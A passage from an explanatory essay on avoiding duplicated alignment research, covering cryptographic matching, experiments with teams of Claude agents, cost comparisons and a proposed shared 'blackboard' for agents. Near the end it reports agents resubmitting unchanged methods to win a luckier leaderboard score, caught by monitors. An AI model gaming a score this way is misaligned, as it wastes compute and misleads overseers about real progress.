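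The intermediary would have to understand the research well enough to judge whether two projects are similar, and its staff would learn a great deal about every company's plans. An organisation that competes with the companies or depends on their money would be a poor choice. Companies could also submit false projects to find out what rivals were doing. Limiting the number of submissions and checking later what became of each project would make this harder but not impossible.

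Companies could rely less on an intermediary by using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two parties find the items their lists have in common without revealing the rest. But it finds only exact matches, and research projects, unlike the genes that the mouse centres divide between them, have no standard identifiers. Matching projects by broad topic labels would be too imprecise. If 200 projects were spread evenly over Arb Research's 70 agendas, each would share its agenda with nearly two others on average, and most of those would probably not be duplicates.

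Rival AI companies have cooperated before. Arb Research lists reports by both Anthropic and OpenAI on a 2025 pilot exercise in which they evaluated each other's models. Describing unfinished research to each other would require more trust. A company might begin with projects it would publish anyway, or with failures, from which rivals would learn less about its next product.

### AI agents that settle on the same ideas

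Experiments with AI agents give unusually direct evidence on duplicated effort in alignment research, because researchers can record everything the agents try. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, is the technical account of the work that Anthropic describes. The researchers used teams of nine agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent worked in a separate computing environment but could share findings in a forum and upload its code for the others.

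Wen and colleagues compared two such teams. They gave each agent in one team a different and deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting training examples, and gave the other team no directions. The directed team reached the 97 percent result within five days. The undirected agents quickly settled on similar ideas and closed less than 70 percent of the gap, though this was still almost three times what two human researchers had achieved in a week.

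To measure how far the agents spread out, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort their ideas into eleven families of method and calculated the entropy at each stage:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i.$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of agents working on family *i*. Nine agents, each in a different family, would give an entropy of 3.2 bits, three in each of three families would give 1.6, and all nine in one family would give zero. Entropy fell quickly in the undirected team, as agents crowded into a few families such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own outputs.

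Both teams had the forum, so access to each other's work was not enough to prevent overlap between agents. Different starting points were more effective, which fits the earlier evidence that assigning tasks prevents more overlap than disclosure alone. But the comparison involved only one team of each kind, and the families were broad enough that two agents working on self-training may have been testing different things.

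Chen and colleagues later studied teams of five agents that used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. Each team tried to correct one fault in a small model, such as sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. The agents began with a shared survey of earlier research. They posted every result and its code to a forum, and a leaderboard ranked the methods. Chen and colleagues intended these tools to help the agents build on each other's work instead of duplicating it.

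The agents converged here too. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach based on a well-known earlier paper. On power seeking, 95 percent used the same broad kind of training. But teams that explored more widely did not score better, and giving five agents different ideas from human researchers did not help either.

The results may differ from those of Wen and colleagues because the studies used different problems. Researchers had already published good approaches to sycophancy, so agents that followed the literature started with good methods. Ways of training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision were less settled, so converging probably did less harm on sycophancy. The human ideas were also specific, and the agents had to implement them faithfully before trying anything else, whereas the directions in the earlier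 study left the agents free to choose.

Chen and colleagues also tested the agents without the forum, using sycophancy as the example. The agents closed 17.1 percent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 23.3 percent with the forum. Each figure comes from a single run. In a separate test of the literature survey, the complete system closed 29.4 percent, so scores for the same system can differ by about as much as the forum's apparent effect. Even if the effect is real, it may have come as much from agents copying good code as from avoiding repeated work.

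Human researchers may be at least as repetitive as agents. When a language model rated ideas for novelty out of 100, the agents' winning methods scored 39 on sycophancy and 42 on power seeking, while the humans' ideas scored 36 and 41. Chen and colleagues then rejected any agent proposal that the model rated as too familiar, and the winning methods' scores rose to 64 and 66. In later safety tests, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. An automated novelty filter can therefore push agents away from familiar ideas, though the new ideas are not always better.

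### What cheap machine labour changes

An hour of duplicated work costs much less when an agent does it. Wen and colleagues spent about $22 per agent-hour, including the cost of training models. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running the agent itself at about $4 an hour and paid their human researchers $150 an hour. But low prices encourage organisations to run many more attempts. The next table compares twenty attempts with 200 on the earlier twenty problems, again with random choices and a 30 percent chance of success.

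| Attempts | Surplus attempts | Solved, independent attempts | Solved, identical attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.2 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| 200 | 180 | 19.0 | 6.0 |

The number of surplus attempts rises 25-fold. If an agent-hour costs about a seventh as much as a human hour, and each attempt takes as long as before, spending on surplus attempts rises more than threefold. The extra spending may be worthwhile if the attempts are independent, because the community then solves almost every problem. If they are identical, ten times as many attempts solve only about two more problems. Copies of one model that read the same papers and choose the same methods would probably make more similar attempts than a group of human researchers would.

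Cheap labour makes each duplicate matter less but can increase the total waste. It also makes variety more valuable, which organisations could increase by using different models and starting points, and by letting agents explore separately before they see each other's results.

People still have to check what the agents find. In the identical case, 200 attempts would produce about 60 successful results on six problems. If each result took two hours to check, people would spend 120 hours on those six problems unless someone grouped the repeats first. Anthropic expects that evaluating results, rather than generating ideas, could become the main bottleneck in alignment research. If so, the biggest loss from a duplicate will be the human attention it takes up.

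Human-run registries would be a poor way to coordinate this work. A team of five agents working for 48 hours costs about $5,300 at $22 per agent-hour. With the shares used in the registry calculation, the expected saving would be 0.75 percent of that, or about $40, which would not pay for an hour of a researcher's time. Agents would therefore have to post and search entries themselves, which might take a few minutes and cost a dollar or two. The record would also need to update immediately, because the agents of Chen and colleagues needed only 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human proposal.

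### A shared record for competing agents

In both experiments, one organisation controlled all the agents and could require them to share everything. If agents belonged to different companies or universities, the problem of priority seen among human researchers would return, because the agents' owners might want to keep promising results private.

In *MACC*, Oyama, Sakurai and Kashima (2026) propose a system for agents with different owners. They warn that adding many agents without rules for sharing information could multiply redundant work and waste computing power. In their design, the agents analyse a common dataset and submit their models to a shared record called a blackboard. It shows each submission's settings, score and intermediate results, and whether the submission is new or an attempt to reproduce someone else's result. An agent can check what others have tried before choosing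 its next experiment.

The blackboard also tracks rewards, which agents can earn for useful intermediate submissions as well as for the best final score. This gives their owners a reason to share early. When one agent reproduces another's result, both receive a reward. Software would adjust the rewards over time, based on which rules had led to efficient and reproducible work.

Oyama and colleagues report no results and present this as an idea to test. The design suits problems with a common dataset and an automatic score, such as the benchmarks that Chen and colleagues used, but much of alignment research has neither. Companies would also have to let their agents publish intermediate results, which many would refuse to do for their most valuable work.

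Rewarding agents for reproducing results could encourage waste. Oyama and colleagues recognise that owners might collude or submit invented results. Even honest agents might repeat whatever was easiest to reproduce. Chen and colleagues saw similar behaviour in their experiments, where the leaderboard rewarded the highest score. Of 1,601 methods, monitors caught 26 that agents had resubmitted unchanged in the hope of a luckier score. A shared record could limit such waste by rewarding only the first one or two reproductions of each result, and by giving a larger reward when the second agent used a different model or dataset.
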